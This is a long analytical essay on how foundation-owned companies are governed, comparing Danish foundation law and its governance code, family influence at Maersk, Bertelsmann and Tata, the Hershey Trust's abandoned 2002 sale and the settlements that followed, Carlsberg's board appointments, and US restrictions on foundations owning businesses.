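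Dutch practice has since become less extreme. Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026) describes certificates whose holders can normally vote by proxy, a right the foundation withholds only when a hostile bidder or an activist shareholder threatens the company. Hansmann and Thomsen regard Danish foundations as a separate case, because most were created by private owners, now long dead, and not by managers looking for an easy way to stay in control. That is a fair distinction about how the foundations began, but a board's loyalties can change after the founder dies.

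### Three families, three positions

At Maersk, the family's influence comes from the posts its members hold. A.P. Møller set up the controlling foundation in 1953. It owns a holding company that has just over half the votes in the shipping group and uses them to elect the group's directors. A separate family foundation owns a smaller block. In 2022, the founder's great-grandson Robert Mærsk Uggla became chair of the shipping group. At the time, he was also chief executive of the holding company, and his mother chaired the foundation.

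Family and charitable interests could conflict over that appointment. The foundation needs someone who can judge the group's chair impartially and replace him if necessary, while a family would like its next generation to succeed. The arrangement resembles Sørensen's double role at Novo Nordisk, except that a family tie doesn't end after two or three years. It may also work well, since a chair who expects to answer to his relatives for decades has a strong reason to plan for the long term.

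Bertelsmann, the German media group, is structured in a way that gives the Mohn family power. Foundations own about four-fifths of the capital and the family owns the rest, but a separate company, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft (BVG), controls all the votes. Family members sit on BVG's steering committee with outsiders. Christoph Mohn, whose father Reinhard created the main foundation, has chaired the group's supervisory board since 2013 and succeeded his mother, Liz Mohn, as head of BVG in 2021. Bosch has a similar structure, but its founding family has far less say.

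In 2006, Bertelsmann paid 4.5 billion euros to buy back a 25.1 percent stake from the Belgian investment company Groupe Bruxelles Lambert, which could otherwise have put the shares on the stock market. A listing would have brought outside scrutiny and made it easier for the foundation to sell some shares and spread its risks. The buyback burdened the group with debt but kept it private, which suited a family that wanted undivided control. Staying private may also have suited the foundation, if its board believed the company would be worth more that way in the long run, so the buyback alone doesn't prove that the family put its own interests ahead of the foundation's.

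The Tata Trusts in India are the most openly divided of the three. Hansmann and Thomsen treat them as effectively industrial foundations. The trusts own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the Tata group's holding company, while the family itself owns a few percent. Under the company's articles, the two main trusts can nominate a third of its directors, and major decisions need those directors' consent. After Ratan Tata died in October 2024, the trustees chose his half-brother Noel as chair.

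In September 2025, four trustees voted against renewing Vijay Singh's term as one of the trusts' nominees at Tata Sons, although Noel Tata, the family's leading member, supported him. The next month, Noel Tata and his allies declined to renew the trusteeship of Mehli Mistry, one of the four. In November, Noel Tata's son Neville joined the board of one of the main trusts. The September vote shows that Noel Tata could lose, but the two later decisions removed an opponent and added a relative, which makes another defeat less likely. Neville Tata's surname matters less than whether the trustees compared him with candidates from outside the family before giving him the seat, as a charity would want to do.

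### Guardians of the purpose or holders of private power?

One argument for having relatives on the board is that they often grew up with the company, remember what the founder wanted and don't depend on its managers for a career. The business also carries the family's name, so they suffer if it declines. If a board elects its own members and nobody else on it has a personal reason to resist the managers, one stubborn descendant could be the only real check on them.

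The case against foundation-owned firms is that a family can give away its money and keep almost everything else, including control of the company. Roosenboom and van der Goot make this precise with a model by the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk. Suppose that staying in control reduces a company's value by *L*, and that the people in control own a fraction *s* of the shares. They bear only *sL* of the loss, so they will keep control whenever it is worth more to them than *sL*. If *L* is 10 million euros and they own 44 percent, they will keep control if it is worth more than 4.4 million euros to them. If they own 19 percent, roughly the Mohn family's stake in Bertelsmann, the threshold falls to 1.9 million.

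If a family has given all its shares to charity, *s* is zero, so control costs the family nothing and the charity bears the whole loss. Relatives can no longer enrich themselves through dividends, but they also no longer lose money when they make a bad appointment or refuse to sell. Only their sense of duty and the other directors still restrain them.

Thomsen notes that some foundation charters also provide for the founder's descendants, perhaps only with a small fixed sum or in emergencies. Relatives who receive what the charter allows have not captured the foundation, but a board that keeps changing the rules in their favour deserves suspicion.

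Appointments reveal more about family control than payments do, because a family can hold power without taking money. Relevant evidence includes whether the board considered outsiders for a post that went to a relative, whether the relative left the room during the decision, and what happened to relatives who performed badly. A record of family members losing votes, as Noel Tata did, is good evidence of independence if the people who outvoted them keep their seats.

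Profit figures can't show which of the two views is right. Researchers would learn more by following foundations for several decades and studying what changed when the last family member left the board, preferably because of an unexpected death, since the company's results could not have caused it. If payments to charity rose and the company became more willing to sell weak businesses, the family had probably been holding the company back. If managers' pay and spending on acquisitions rose instead, as spending on acquisitions did at Ahold, the family had probably been restraining the managers.

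## What does the Hershey Trust show about trustees whom no one can vote out?

Milton and Catherine Hershey had no children, so the trust they created has no founding family to guard or exploit it. Its main outside overseer is Pennsylvania's elected attorney general. In 2002 one attorney general helped block the sale of the Hershey chocolate company. A later one twice settled allegations that the trustees had put their own interests first.

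### A school that controls a chocolate company

In 1909 the Hersheys founded a boarding school for orphan boys in the Pennsylvania town that their company was building. In 1918 Milton gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million. The school now admits poor boys and girls of any race who lack adequate care from a parent.

The trustee is a separate firm, the Hershey Trust Company, whose self-electing board also runs the school, invests its endowment and casts its votes at the chocolate company. In 2002 the trust had about 77 percent of the chocolate company's votes and 32 percent of its equity (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*), close to its more recent holdings.

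Beneficiaries of a private trust can sue trustees they suspect of mismanagement, but a charitable trust serves a purpose instead of named people, so the state attorney general traditionally sues on the public's behalf. The school's alumni association tried to gain a similar right to sue. Its complaints had led to an investigation and a reform agreement between the trustees and the attorney general. According to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*, the agreement was later modified because the trustees thought reorganising their board had made the reforms unnecessary, and the association sued to undo the change.

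A lower appeals court let the case go ahead, but one judge dissented, calling the decision "a dangerous expansion of standing". The state Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, quotes that dissent. The Supreme Court ruled against the association in December 2006. The people who knew the school best could still complain to the attorney general, but they could not sue the trustees if the attorney general did nothing.

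### The sale that the trustees abandoned

In July 2002, Hershey shares made up 57 percent of the trust's $5.8 billion, and the trustees wanted to diversify. Spreading money across many companies can greatly reduce risk without lowering the expected return, even though share prices tend to move together. The trustees' investment adviser later testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's.

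The trustees seemed to have the support of both the law and their overseer. The trust deed gave them "full power and authority" over investments and, unlike many Danish charters, did not require them to keep the company. The attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify in December 2001.

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the plan on 25 July. The company's chief executive told employees he disagreed with it, and residents began a campaign called "Derail the Sale", with a rally and yard signs. Six former trustees also objected. Mike Fisher, the attorney general and the Republican candidate for governor that November, opposed the sale, and so did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell.

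Fisher first pressed the trustees to diversify another way. When they refused to drop the sale, he asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that supervises trusts, to require its approval for any sale. On 23 August he asked it to stop the trustees from selling in the meantime.

Fisher's main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient factories, probably starting with the old main plant in Hershey. Fisher's office conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but argued that it did not have to sell within days or weeks. It also argued that the public at large is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its purpose, and that the jobs its investments happen to support are not part of that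 purpose.

The court blocked the sale on 4 September. Judge Warren Morgan's written opinion relied mainly on the likely harm to employees and the local community. He added that the school's income had always exceeded its costs, so it did not need the sale. Three years earlier, in a dispute over whether the trust could pay for a research and teaching institute, Morgan had found that the Hersheys mainly intended to care for as many children as the income allowed. By that standard, the school could always use more money to admit more children.

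The trustees appealed the order, which barred them from any agreement that could commit the trust to a sale. The appeals court upheld it by four votes to one (Colins, 2002, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*). The majority asked only whether Morgan had any reasonable grounds for issuing it. In his dissent, Judge Pellegrini objected that the trustees had not yet decided to sell anything. He wrote that the attorney general could take part in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania if he could step in that early.

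By then the trustees had already abandoned the sale. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, partly in its own stock, and had promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury had jointly offered $10.5 billion. On 17 September, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home, so the vote is poor evidence of what they thought was best for the school.

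Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* condemns how the attorney general and the courts handled the case, but accepts that a trustee could reasonably have taken either side. It also notes that Milton Hershey himself more than once considered selling the company.

In November the seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale left the board, along with three who had opposed it. Four new members joined, all from central Pennsylvania. The state also changed its law to require trustees of a charity to consider how important a business is to the local economy. They must also notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state before selling a controlling stake that came from the founder.

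If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and to prevent serious harm to the trust's assets or purpose. Trustees who only want to reduce risk could hardly prove that about a healthy company, so the law nearly gives the attorney general a veto.

### What investors thought a sale was worth

Klick and Sitkoff used these events to estimate what the trustees' control had cost. An owner with 77 percent of the votes can already make a company adopt any policy that would raise its value. If the trustees had been doing so, news of a sale should have left the price of the publicly traded shares unchanged, or lowered it because the other shareholders would lose a diligent overseer. A rise would mean investors expected the company to be worth more under another owner.

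Their method, an event study, compares a share's return on a given day with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that relationship from the 100 trading days before the announcement:

expected return on Hershey shares = λ + φ × return on the S&P 500

Here λ is a constant, and φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the abnormal returns in the earlier period, about 1.2 percentage points, shows how unusual the day was. The event window ran from 25 July to 18 September 2002.

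| Date | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% | 21.3 |
| 4 September | Court blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% | −3.9 |
| 18 September | First trading after trustees give up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% | −9.8 |

The first and last of these movements are very unlikely to be chance. Whatever the distribution of returns, the probability of a result more than *k* standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/*k*². This limit is 0.2 percent for the movement on 25 July and 1 percent for the one on 18 September. Klick and Sitkoff also compared the three days with 600 randomly chosen days, and both large movements remained highly significant. The fall on the day of the court order was not significant at the usual 5 percent level in that comparison,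 and the shares recovered much of it the next day.

Something else may have contributed to the July jump, because three of Hershey's six listed competitors also rose unusually that day. Adjusting for their movements reduces Hershey's abnormal return from 25.5 to 22.6 percent.

Klick and Sitkoff calculated from the July figure that the company was worth $2.7 billion more on the open market than under the trustees. The trust's portion was about $850 million, or 15 percent of its total value. They treated that sum as the trust's agency costs and argued that the attorney general had made those costs permanent. That loss was roughly $67,000 per resident of Hershey, and they thought it would have been better to sell the shares and give the extra money to the town.

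These dollar amounts are too high. Klick and Sitkoff multiplied the 25.5 percent return by the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion, but a return is a percentage of the price before the jump. At that price, $62.50 a share, the company was worth about $8.5 billion, so the gain was about $2.2 billion and the trust's part about $700 million.

The loss from blocking the sale is harder to measure. The shares fell $8.81 on the final day, cutting the company's value by about $1.2 billion. Klick and Sitkoff chose not to use this figure because investors had already allowed for the chance that the sale would fail. Suppose investors expected $89 a share with a sale and $65 without one. The price of $73.81 on 17 September would then imply about a 37 percent chance of a sale, so the next day's fall would reflect only part of the difference. However, the shares ended at $65.00, above their starting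 price of $62.50. Klick and Sitkoff suspect that the scare had pushed managers to run the company better, though they could not test this.

### Was the lost premium a cost of bad oversight?

A rise in the share price does not by itself show that the trustees had been careless. Buyers usually pay more than the market price for control, even of a well-run company, because they expect savings from a merger or because their managers want a larger business. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge this but say it makes no difference, because trustees who could have sold at a premium and did not still gave up money that could have gone to the school.

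That is a fair standard for a trust that needs only income from its company. But under it, every owner who turns down a high price is wasteful, including a Danish foundation whose charter forbids a sale. It also obscures who was responsible, because the trustees were trying to collect the premium when the attorney general and the court stopped them.

The company's earlier history is better evidence of weak ownership. Once its managers knew that the school depended on the company's dividends, they became wary of new methods. Demand boomed after the Second World War, but Milton Hershey's successor was so worried about cocoa prices that he rationed the company's products instead of building more capacity. Mars overtook the company in the 1970s. Klick and Sitkoff treat such caution as another form of agency cost, since a trust with varied investments could have let the company take more risks.

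Hansmann and Thomsen reply that the study covers one incident at one company. They add that the study's charts show Hershey outperforming its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the attempted sale, and that Hershey had done so consistently for at least 35 years.

The first objection limits how far the result applies to other trusts, and Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that they cannot estimate agency costs elsewhere from one case. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a company can do better than its competitors and still be worth more to another owner. Hershey's record was also not consistently good. In October 2007 the trust's chairman complained that Hershey's share price had grown half as fast as the S&P 500 since January 2002.

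### Later bids and a change of directors

The trustees did use their votes in 2007. In February the company had announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs and open a factory in Mexico. In October the trust publicly criticised the company's "unsatisfactory performance". The chief executive resigned, and the trust replaced most of the board. As at Novo Nordisk in 2025, an owner that no shareholder could remove was willing to dismiss the people running its company, although by the chairman's account the shares had by then lagged for more than five years.

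The trust also promised in 2007 to keep control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, later made two offers for Hershey. In June 2016 it offered about $23 billion, or $107 a share, and Hershey's board unanimously refused. In December 2024 the trust reportedly turned down another preliminary offer as too low. If the trustees objected only to the price, they might sell for more, but Pennsylvania's 2002 law would still let the attorney general challenge a sale.

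Keeping the shares probably cost the school less than the events of 2002 suggested. Hershey split each share in two in 2004, so Wrigley's $89 offer equals $44.50 per share after the split. Mondelez's 2016 offer was 2.4 times that, and the S&P 500 rose by about the same factor between the two bids. This comparison leaves out dividends and uses two rejected bids, so it is only a rough guide. It also doesn't show that the trustees were wrong to worry in 2002, because they were concerned about what would happen to the school if the company did badly.

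### Pay, perks and two settlements

The next dispute was about the trustees' own conduct. In 2011 Robert Reese, a former board member, accused the board of financial irregularities. He withdrew the charges when the board did not retain him, but the attorney general's office continued to investigate. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* describes the main allegations:

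- The trust had bought a golf course, in which several trustees held an interest, at several times its appraised value.
- Trustees received excessive perks, such as free golf passes and hotel rooms.
- The trust had paid $15,000 to sponsor a political event of the state Republican Party.

The same report says that LeRoy Zimmerman, himself a former Pennsylvania attorney general, had reportedly received about $500,000 a year for serving on three related boards. According to Klick and Sitkoff, he had advised opponents of the 2002 sale before he became the trust's chairman.

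Kathleen Kane settled the case within five months of becoming attorney general in 2013. She dismissed the charges about conflicts and perks, accepted the price of the golf course as reasonable for the school's long-term use, and attributed the political payment to an invoicing error. The trustees agreed to new rules on pay, travel and conflicts of interest, but Kane imposed no penalties. Some observers called the settlement a "whitewash", while the alumni association welcomed it.

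One of the new rules banned trustees and their relatives from giving money to candidates for attorney general or for judge of the Orphans' Court. The attorney general, who oversees the trust, and the judges, who hear its cases, are elected, so before the ban wealthy trustees could have helped pay for their campaigns.

Within three years the trust was in trouble again. According to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*, the board had spent more than $3.6 million on lawyers, who investigated its own members and cleared all of them. About $3 million went to investigating whether two trustees had traded Hershey shares on inside information. Another $650,000 went to investigating whether a former chairman had broken the conflict-of-interest rules when his son got an internship with a firm that managed some of the trust's money.

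The attorney general's office said in its announcement of the new agreement, published by FOX43, that it had been examining whether the trust had kept to the 2013 one. The table compares the two settlements.

| Subject | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who had to leave | None | Five of ten, by the end of 2017 |
| Length of service | No limit | Ten years, with one extra year in special cases |
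| Basic yearly pay | $30,000, plus $4,500 for each long meeting attended | $110,000, or at most $80,000 for trustees who also sit on an affiliated company's board |
| New appointments | "Best efforts" to find people with relevant experience | The same, plus 30 days' notice to the attorney general |
| Trustees on the chocolate company's board | At most three | At most three, and never the school's president or the trust company's chief executive |
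| Financial penalty | None | None |

Two of the five departing trustees had served since 2001, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). They stayed on the board through the attempted sale, the shake-up that followed and the first settlement. Without the new limit, the earlier rules would not have made them leave.

The pay rule was less strict than it sounds. Under the 2013 formula, an ordinary trustee would have had to attend 18 long meetings a year to earn $110,000, although the agreement allowed increases after a pay study. That figure was also about eight times the average fee in Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish sample. Part of the gap is reasonable, because Hershey's trustees were responsible for a school and a $12 billion endowment. But a fee that large gives trustees a reason to stay and to avoid offending the colleagues who decide whether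 to re-elect them.

The conflict-of-interest rule became much more specific and now prohibits trustees and their relatives from asking the trust's staff to help someone get a job with one of the trust's business partners. The prohibited conduct closely matches the internship that the board's lawyers had cleared. The attorney general's office did not ask for the $3.6 million back, calling repayment "unwarranted".

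### Whom did the attorney general protect?

In 2002 Attorney General Fisher put the town ahead of the school. His office agreed that the trust should diversify, but he said there were better ways to do it than selling the company. Yet Hershey shares fell only from 57 percent of the trust's assets in 2002 to 54 percent in 2005. The best argument for his position is that the Hersheys saw the school, the company and the town as parts of one project, and the deed does give local children priority for places. However, the deed reserves the trust's income for the school alone and contains nothing about protecting jobs.

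The town did not get lasting protection either, as the job cuts of 2007 showed. A sale to Wrigley might have been no safer, because Mars bought Wrigley in 2008 and a new owner could have reconsidered Wrigley's promise to keep the factories open.

Fisher tried to gain politically. His campaign advertisements claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, though he lost the election by almost ten points. His private motives are unknown, but they may not matter much, because Rendell took the same position and would probably also have opposed the sale as attorney general. Any elected overseer has a reason to favour the town's workers over the school's pupils, since the workers can vote and the pupils are children, some of them from other states.

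This adds a fifth route of capture to the four described at the start. A controlling foundation can come to serve the community around its company, with the help of the official who should be holding it to its purpose. The trustees' departures also suggest this. Ten left within two months of an attempt to reduce the school's risk, but none had to leave in 2013, after allegations that trustees had enriched themselves.

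The first settlement changed the rules but left the same people to apply them, which is largely why a second was needed. The board still chose its own members, with no limit on how long they served, and it hired the lawyers who investigated it. A specific ban on the internship request would have been more useful than a general policy that expensive lawyers could interpret leniently.

The trust's wealth made the problem worse. In 2016 it had about $6 million for each of the school's roughly 2,000 pupils, so $3.6 million in legal fees did not threaten any pupil's place. A poorer charity would have had to explain such a bill to donors or cut its services. The loss at Hershey was less visible because it consisted of children the school could have admitted but did not. The school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963, although its endowment had grown enormously.

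The 2016 terms deal with long service and some conflicts, but they rely on the attorney general to pay attention. Thirty days' notice gives the office time to object to a poor candidate, but the announced terms do not include a veto or let anyone else propose a better candidate. When the office negotiated the terms, Attorney General Kane was under indictment for leaking secret grand jury material and lying about it, and had lost her licence to practise law. She was later convicted and resigned.

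## Which laws and appointment rules keep foundation boards in check?

In Pennsylvania, an elected attorney general oversees the Hershey trustees along with the state's other charities. Denmark has a special law for foundations that own or run businesses, and a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises them. Its officials aren't elected, so they have less reason than Pennsylvania's attorney general to favour a company's workers over the charity.

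### What Danish law requires

The Danish parliament passed a law on foundations in 1984 and thoroughly revised the rules in 2014. The current text is *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2025), published in Retsinformation, the state's legal database. Under this Act, the founder must give up the assets irrevocably, nobody outside the foundation may own them, and the management must be independent of the founder. The board must have at least three members and may serve only the foundation's purpose and interests.

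Several provisions address the routes of capture described earlier.

| Possible captor | What the Act does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | They may not appoint foundation directors, and no current company executive may chair the foundation without the authority's consent | Former executives may join the board and chair it |
| Founding family | The founder and close relatives may not form a majority without the authority's consent | Other directors may still defer to them |
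| The directors themselves | They may not borrow from the foundation, receive more than the usual pay or help decide on their own contracts | Their firms may still sell services to the foundation |
| Outside investors | It has no comparable rule | A company may come to depend on an investor's money |

The Act did not stop Sørensen from leading both Novo Nordisk's board and its foundation, because the chair of a company's board is not one of its executives. The Act also lets a charter reserve grants or paid jobs for the founder's relatives, but only for those alive when the foundation began and for one later generation. A charter can reserve board seats for the family without this limit, so the family can keep its influence long after its claim to grants and jobs has ended.

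The rule on contracts still lets a foundation buy services from a firm that one of its directors owns, according to an answer from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The foundation must pay market prices and the director must take no part in the decision, so the other directors have to judge whether a colleague's price is fair.

Foundations publish audited accounts, and the auditor must immediately report to the authority any significant breach of the law or charter. The board normally chooses the auditor for a year at a time, but the authority can add a second auditor at the foundation's expense. The public sees less than the authority. For example, a foundation must send the authority a list of everyone who received a grant, but can keep the list from the public by filing it separately from the accounts.

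The authority can order a board to obey the law and the charter, and the board needs the authority's consent for extraordinary steps that might endanger the charter or the foundation's survival. The authority can't overrule an ordinary business decision. Thomsen and Kavadis describe passivity and self-dealing as latent risks of boards that choose their own members. The Danish rules are strict about self-dealing but can do little about a passive board that approves whatever the company's managers propose.

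A later bill, *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, would repeal some requirements, including the duty to report the cost of setting up a foundation.

### How often does the authority step in?

The authority can remove a director who goes bankrupt, behaves in a way unworthy of the post, or proves unfit for it. Poor profits alone are not grounds for removal. In 2018 Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent removal, at a foundation created to evade creditors. The case was so unusual that parliament debated it.

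There was probably at least one more removal. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) investigated a foundation's grants, loans and pay between 2014 and 2016, and filed its decision under headings that include the removal of directors. There seems to be no official count of removals, but they are evidently rare among more than a thousand foundations.

The number of removals also understates what the authority does, because it can block an appointment before it takes effect. In 2024 it announced that it would refuse to register a foundation's new director unless the foundation made a new decision. Denmark's business appeals board, Erhvervsankenævnet, upheld the refusal in *Ankenævnet stadfæster Erhvervsstyrelsens nægtelse af at registrere BB som bestyrelsesmedlem* (2025), citing the rules on charters and majority votes. Some directors may also resign when an investigation begins. A low number of removals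 could therefore mean that boards behave well, that quiet pressure works, or that the authority is lenient.

Hansmann and Thomsen report that cuts in directors' fees are also rare. The Act limits pay to what is usual for the work and reasonable given the finances of the foundation, or of the whole group if the foundation owns companies. The limit based on usual pay is partly circular, since it would rise if most foundations raised their fees. The limit based on finances restrains poor foundations more than rich ones.

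In one investigation, Erhvervsstyrelsen (2024) asked a foundation with a working chair to prove that its board had approved five years of administration fees. The board replied that it had discussed the fees when it approved the accounts but had not recorded this in the minutes. It had set the fees by adjusting earlier years' amounts for extra work and rising prices. Fees set this casually can rise gradually without anyone intending to exploit the foundation.

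The low average fee in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, just over $13,000 a year, is reassuring but incomplete evidence. In their narrower comparison of the 14 foundation-owned firms with listed shares and the 14 largest other listed companies, average pay was roughly equal, although the foundation-owned firms were almost twice as large. The $13,000 also appears to cover only the foundation's own fee. At many foundations the whole board also served at the company, where directors could receive a second fee.

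### What the governance code adds

A committee on foundation governance publishes a code that goes further than the Act. It first appeared in 2014, and the current version, *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse 2025* (2025), applies to financial years beginning in 2025 or later. Boards must follow each recommendation or explain why they don't and what they do instead. Departing from the code is not a breach, and the authority can only demand an explanation, or a better one if the first is obviously groundless.

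The main recommendations on independence are:

- At least a third of the directors, not counting those whom employees elect, should be independent.
- Most of the foundation's directors should not also be directors or executives of the operating company.
- Directors should serve terms of two to four years, subject to an age limit that the foundation chooses, though it may exempt the founder's family.
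- Directors should receive fixed pay, and the accounts should show what each one earns from the foundation and its companies together.

The definition of independence excludes recent executives, people who have recently received large grants, anyone who has served for more than 12 years, and close relatives of people who are not independent. But the board itself decides which of its members qualify.

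A foundation can follow these recommendations and still have a board that managers dominate. On a board of nine, three directors must be independent. The other six could all be long-serving allies of the company's managers, and four of them could sit on the company's board. The six would win every vote by six to three, including votes on new directors.

The Act's requirement of independence from the founder is similarly modest. According to an answer published by Folketinget, it normally means that a third of the board must be independent. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2021) stressed that a board may include dependent directors as long as enough of the others are independent, and that it judges a relationship more by its substance than its form. The Danish requirement is still stricter than Germany's rules, which Eldar and Ørberg note allow a founder to be the only member of the governing board.

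The newest version of the code gives outsiders more information. *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), an article in a Nordic company-law journal, describes two new recommendations. One is that foundations should disclose significant transactions with any company that a director or a director's close relative helps manage or holds a stake of at least 5 percent in, even if the price was fair. Disclosure at least lets a journalist or grant recipient ask questions that the other directors might avoid.

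### Did the 1984 law make foundations give more?

In the government's 1982 survey, 64.4 percent of enterprise foundations distributed nothing, and the rest gave away at most 22 percent of all the foundations' income. The government included these figures in its bill, so it had an interest in showing the problem was serious.

Under the current Act, boards must distribute money to the purposes in the charter but may set aside reasonable reserves. If grants are clearly out of proportion to a foundation's means, the authority can ask the board to reconsider. It can order a change if the amount might violate the charter.

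Eldar and Ørberg cite two cases from a 2009 legal commentary to support their view that regulation has largely solved the problem. In the first, a foundation had earned large surpluses for years without making any grants, and argued that fierce competition forced it to strengthen its businesses. The authority told it to distribute money anyway. The second case involves the foundation whose company paid out only 6 percent of its surplus. The board argued that the company's own investments and donations made up for the low payout, but the authority replied that the board should have used its power as shareholder to obtain more.

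These cases show that the authority was willing to enforce the duty, but not how many foundations changed their behaviour. Eldar and Ørberg cite no later survey to compare with 1982, which may also have been an untypical year. Denmark changed the tax treatment of gifts to foundations in 1987, so even a clear rise in grants would not be due to the 1984 law alone. Schröder and Thomsen's finding that foundation-owned firms pay relatively high dividends fits the optimistic view, but it concerns listed companies in many countries and doesn't cover what the foundations do with the money.

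Many charters also leave unclear how much a foundation should give. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that Danish law doesn't require a foundation to have a charitable purpose. A foundation like Hempel's, which must put its companies first, can defend large reserves as following its founder's wishes. The 1984 law and its successors probably ended the most blatant hoarding, but the evidence for this is legal duties and individual cases, not measurements of how foundations behaved.

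Other countries rely less on a regulator's judgement. Swedish courts, for example, have interpreted the tax exemption rules to mean that a foundation must use about 80 percent of its net return for its charitable purpose. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* finds that European rules on directors' pay are very similar, while the powers of supervisory authorities differ substantially. Those differences matter because a flexible standard like Denmark's depends on the authority to apply it well.

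### Who should choose the directors?

Danish foundations fill their boards in four main ways, often in combination.

| Method | Extent in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting directors choose | The usual method | Towards people like themselves |
| The charter reserves seats for the family | Relatives hold about 10% of seats, reserved or not | Towards the family's standing and careers |
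| Employees elect some directors | 21% of foundations, about 7% of seats | Towards jobs |
| An outside body appoints | Some foundations, including all of Carlsberg's board | Towards that body's own interests |

The committee behind the code warns that a board that elects its own members can become closed and slow to bring in new people. It suggests a nominating committee and a structured search, but the sitting directors would still run both.

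Employees have a legal right to elect a third of the board, though few use it. They could be valuable overseers, because they see how the company works and don't rely on its managers for information. But their jobs depend on the company, so they might resist a sale or closure that would serve the charity. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the Act also limits employee directors to matters that concern the business and gives them no vote when the board chooses new members.

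Of the four appointment methods, only appointment by an outside body takes the choice of directors away from everyone in the foundation, the family and the company. The outside body can decline to reappoint a director who has grown too close to the managers, although only the authority can dismiss one mid-term. Whether this keeps the board in check depends on the outside body's own aims.

### The scholars who own a brewery

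The brewer J.C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and according to Hansmann and Thomsen it has controlled the brewery since 1882. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses all five of the foundation's directors from among its own members. The Academy also elects its own members, so a self-electing body still ultimately controls the appointments. But the Academy is much larger than a foundation's board, and scholars rather than brewers decide who joins it.

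This arrangement has kept the company's managers from choosing their own overseers, but it has not always kept the foundation and the company separate. From 2012 until early 2022, the physicist Flemming Besenbacher chaired both the foundation and the brewing group. Sørensen later took on the same double role at Novo Nordisk. Unlike Sørensen, Besenbacher had no record as the company's chief executive to defend, but as chair of the foundation he too had to judge a company board that he led.

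Different people then took the two posts. Majken Schultz, a professor of management, became the foundation's chair. Henrik Poulsen, a former energy executive who later left Novo Nordisk's board with Lund, became the brewing group's chair. An academic electorate can evidently choose a chair who understands companies, and the foundation can use its votes to elect experienced business people to the company's board.

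The harm from having less business knowledge on the board is hard to measure. Control by scholars did not prevent Carlsberg from becoming the world's fourth-largest brewing group, but this is a single case. Hansmann and Thomsen's index doesn't record who appoints a foundation's directors, so it can't show whether Carlsberg would have done better under a different board. Scholars may also find it harder than business people to challenge a confident chief executive. The foundation's willingness to own a smaller part of the brewery, which made it easier to raise outside money, could reflect either good judgement or deference to managers who wanted to expand.

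The Academy has its own interest, because the foundation funds scientific research and the foundation's directors come from the community that receives the grants. Directors fail the code's test if they have recently received large grants or help lead an organisation that has repeatedly received them, but an ordinary professor whose colleagues receive the money would pass.

This conflict of interest might even help. Scholars who want more money for research have a reason to demand dividends and to resist managers who would rather keep the profits. Most foundations seem to have lacked that pressure in 1982. The same motive would be less useful at a socially oriented firm, where the outside appointer would need to care about how the company behaves.

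### The American ban and its gaps

American lawmakers dealt with similar abuses by making it too expensive for most foundations to own companies. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 applies to private foundations, charities that typically get most of their money from one or a few donors. A private foundation that holds more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares must sell the excess in time or pay a tax of up to 200 percent on it. Private foundations must also distribute at least 5 percent of their assets each year.

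The payout rule alone would make it hard for a foundation to keep control of many companies. Suppose a foundation's only asset is $1 billion of shares that pay a 2 percent dividend. It receives $20 million a year but must distribute $50 million. Unless the company pays more or someone donates the difference, the foundation has to sell about 3 percent of its shares every year. The Danish standard of reasonable distributions avoids this problem but gives foundations more room to hoard.

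Eldar and Ørberg describe two exceptions to the limit on shareholdings. Congress created one for Newman's Own, a food company that gives its profits to charity. To qualify, the foundation must own all the voting shares, the company must pass on all its net operating income, and the main donors and their families may not control both the foundation and the company. Novo Nordisk could not qualify, because outside investors hold some of its votes and it reinvests part of its profits.

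The other exception covers investments that a foundation makes mainly to advance its charitable purpose, such as cheap loans to disadvantaged small businesses. The foundation must vet the recipient, sign an agreement on how the recipient will use the money, collect regular reports and disclose the investment to the tax authorities. Eldar and Ørberg think the paperwork and the risk of penalties discourage many foundations from making these investments.

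Public charities, which include hospitals, universities and organisations that draw on many donors, face neither the 20 percent limit nor the 5 percent rule. They can control a business that has outside investors almost without restriction. They may owe tax on income from a business unrelated to their mission, but planners interpret "related" generously. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was a public charity, so the 1969 limit did not prevent it from controlling a company.

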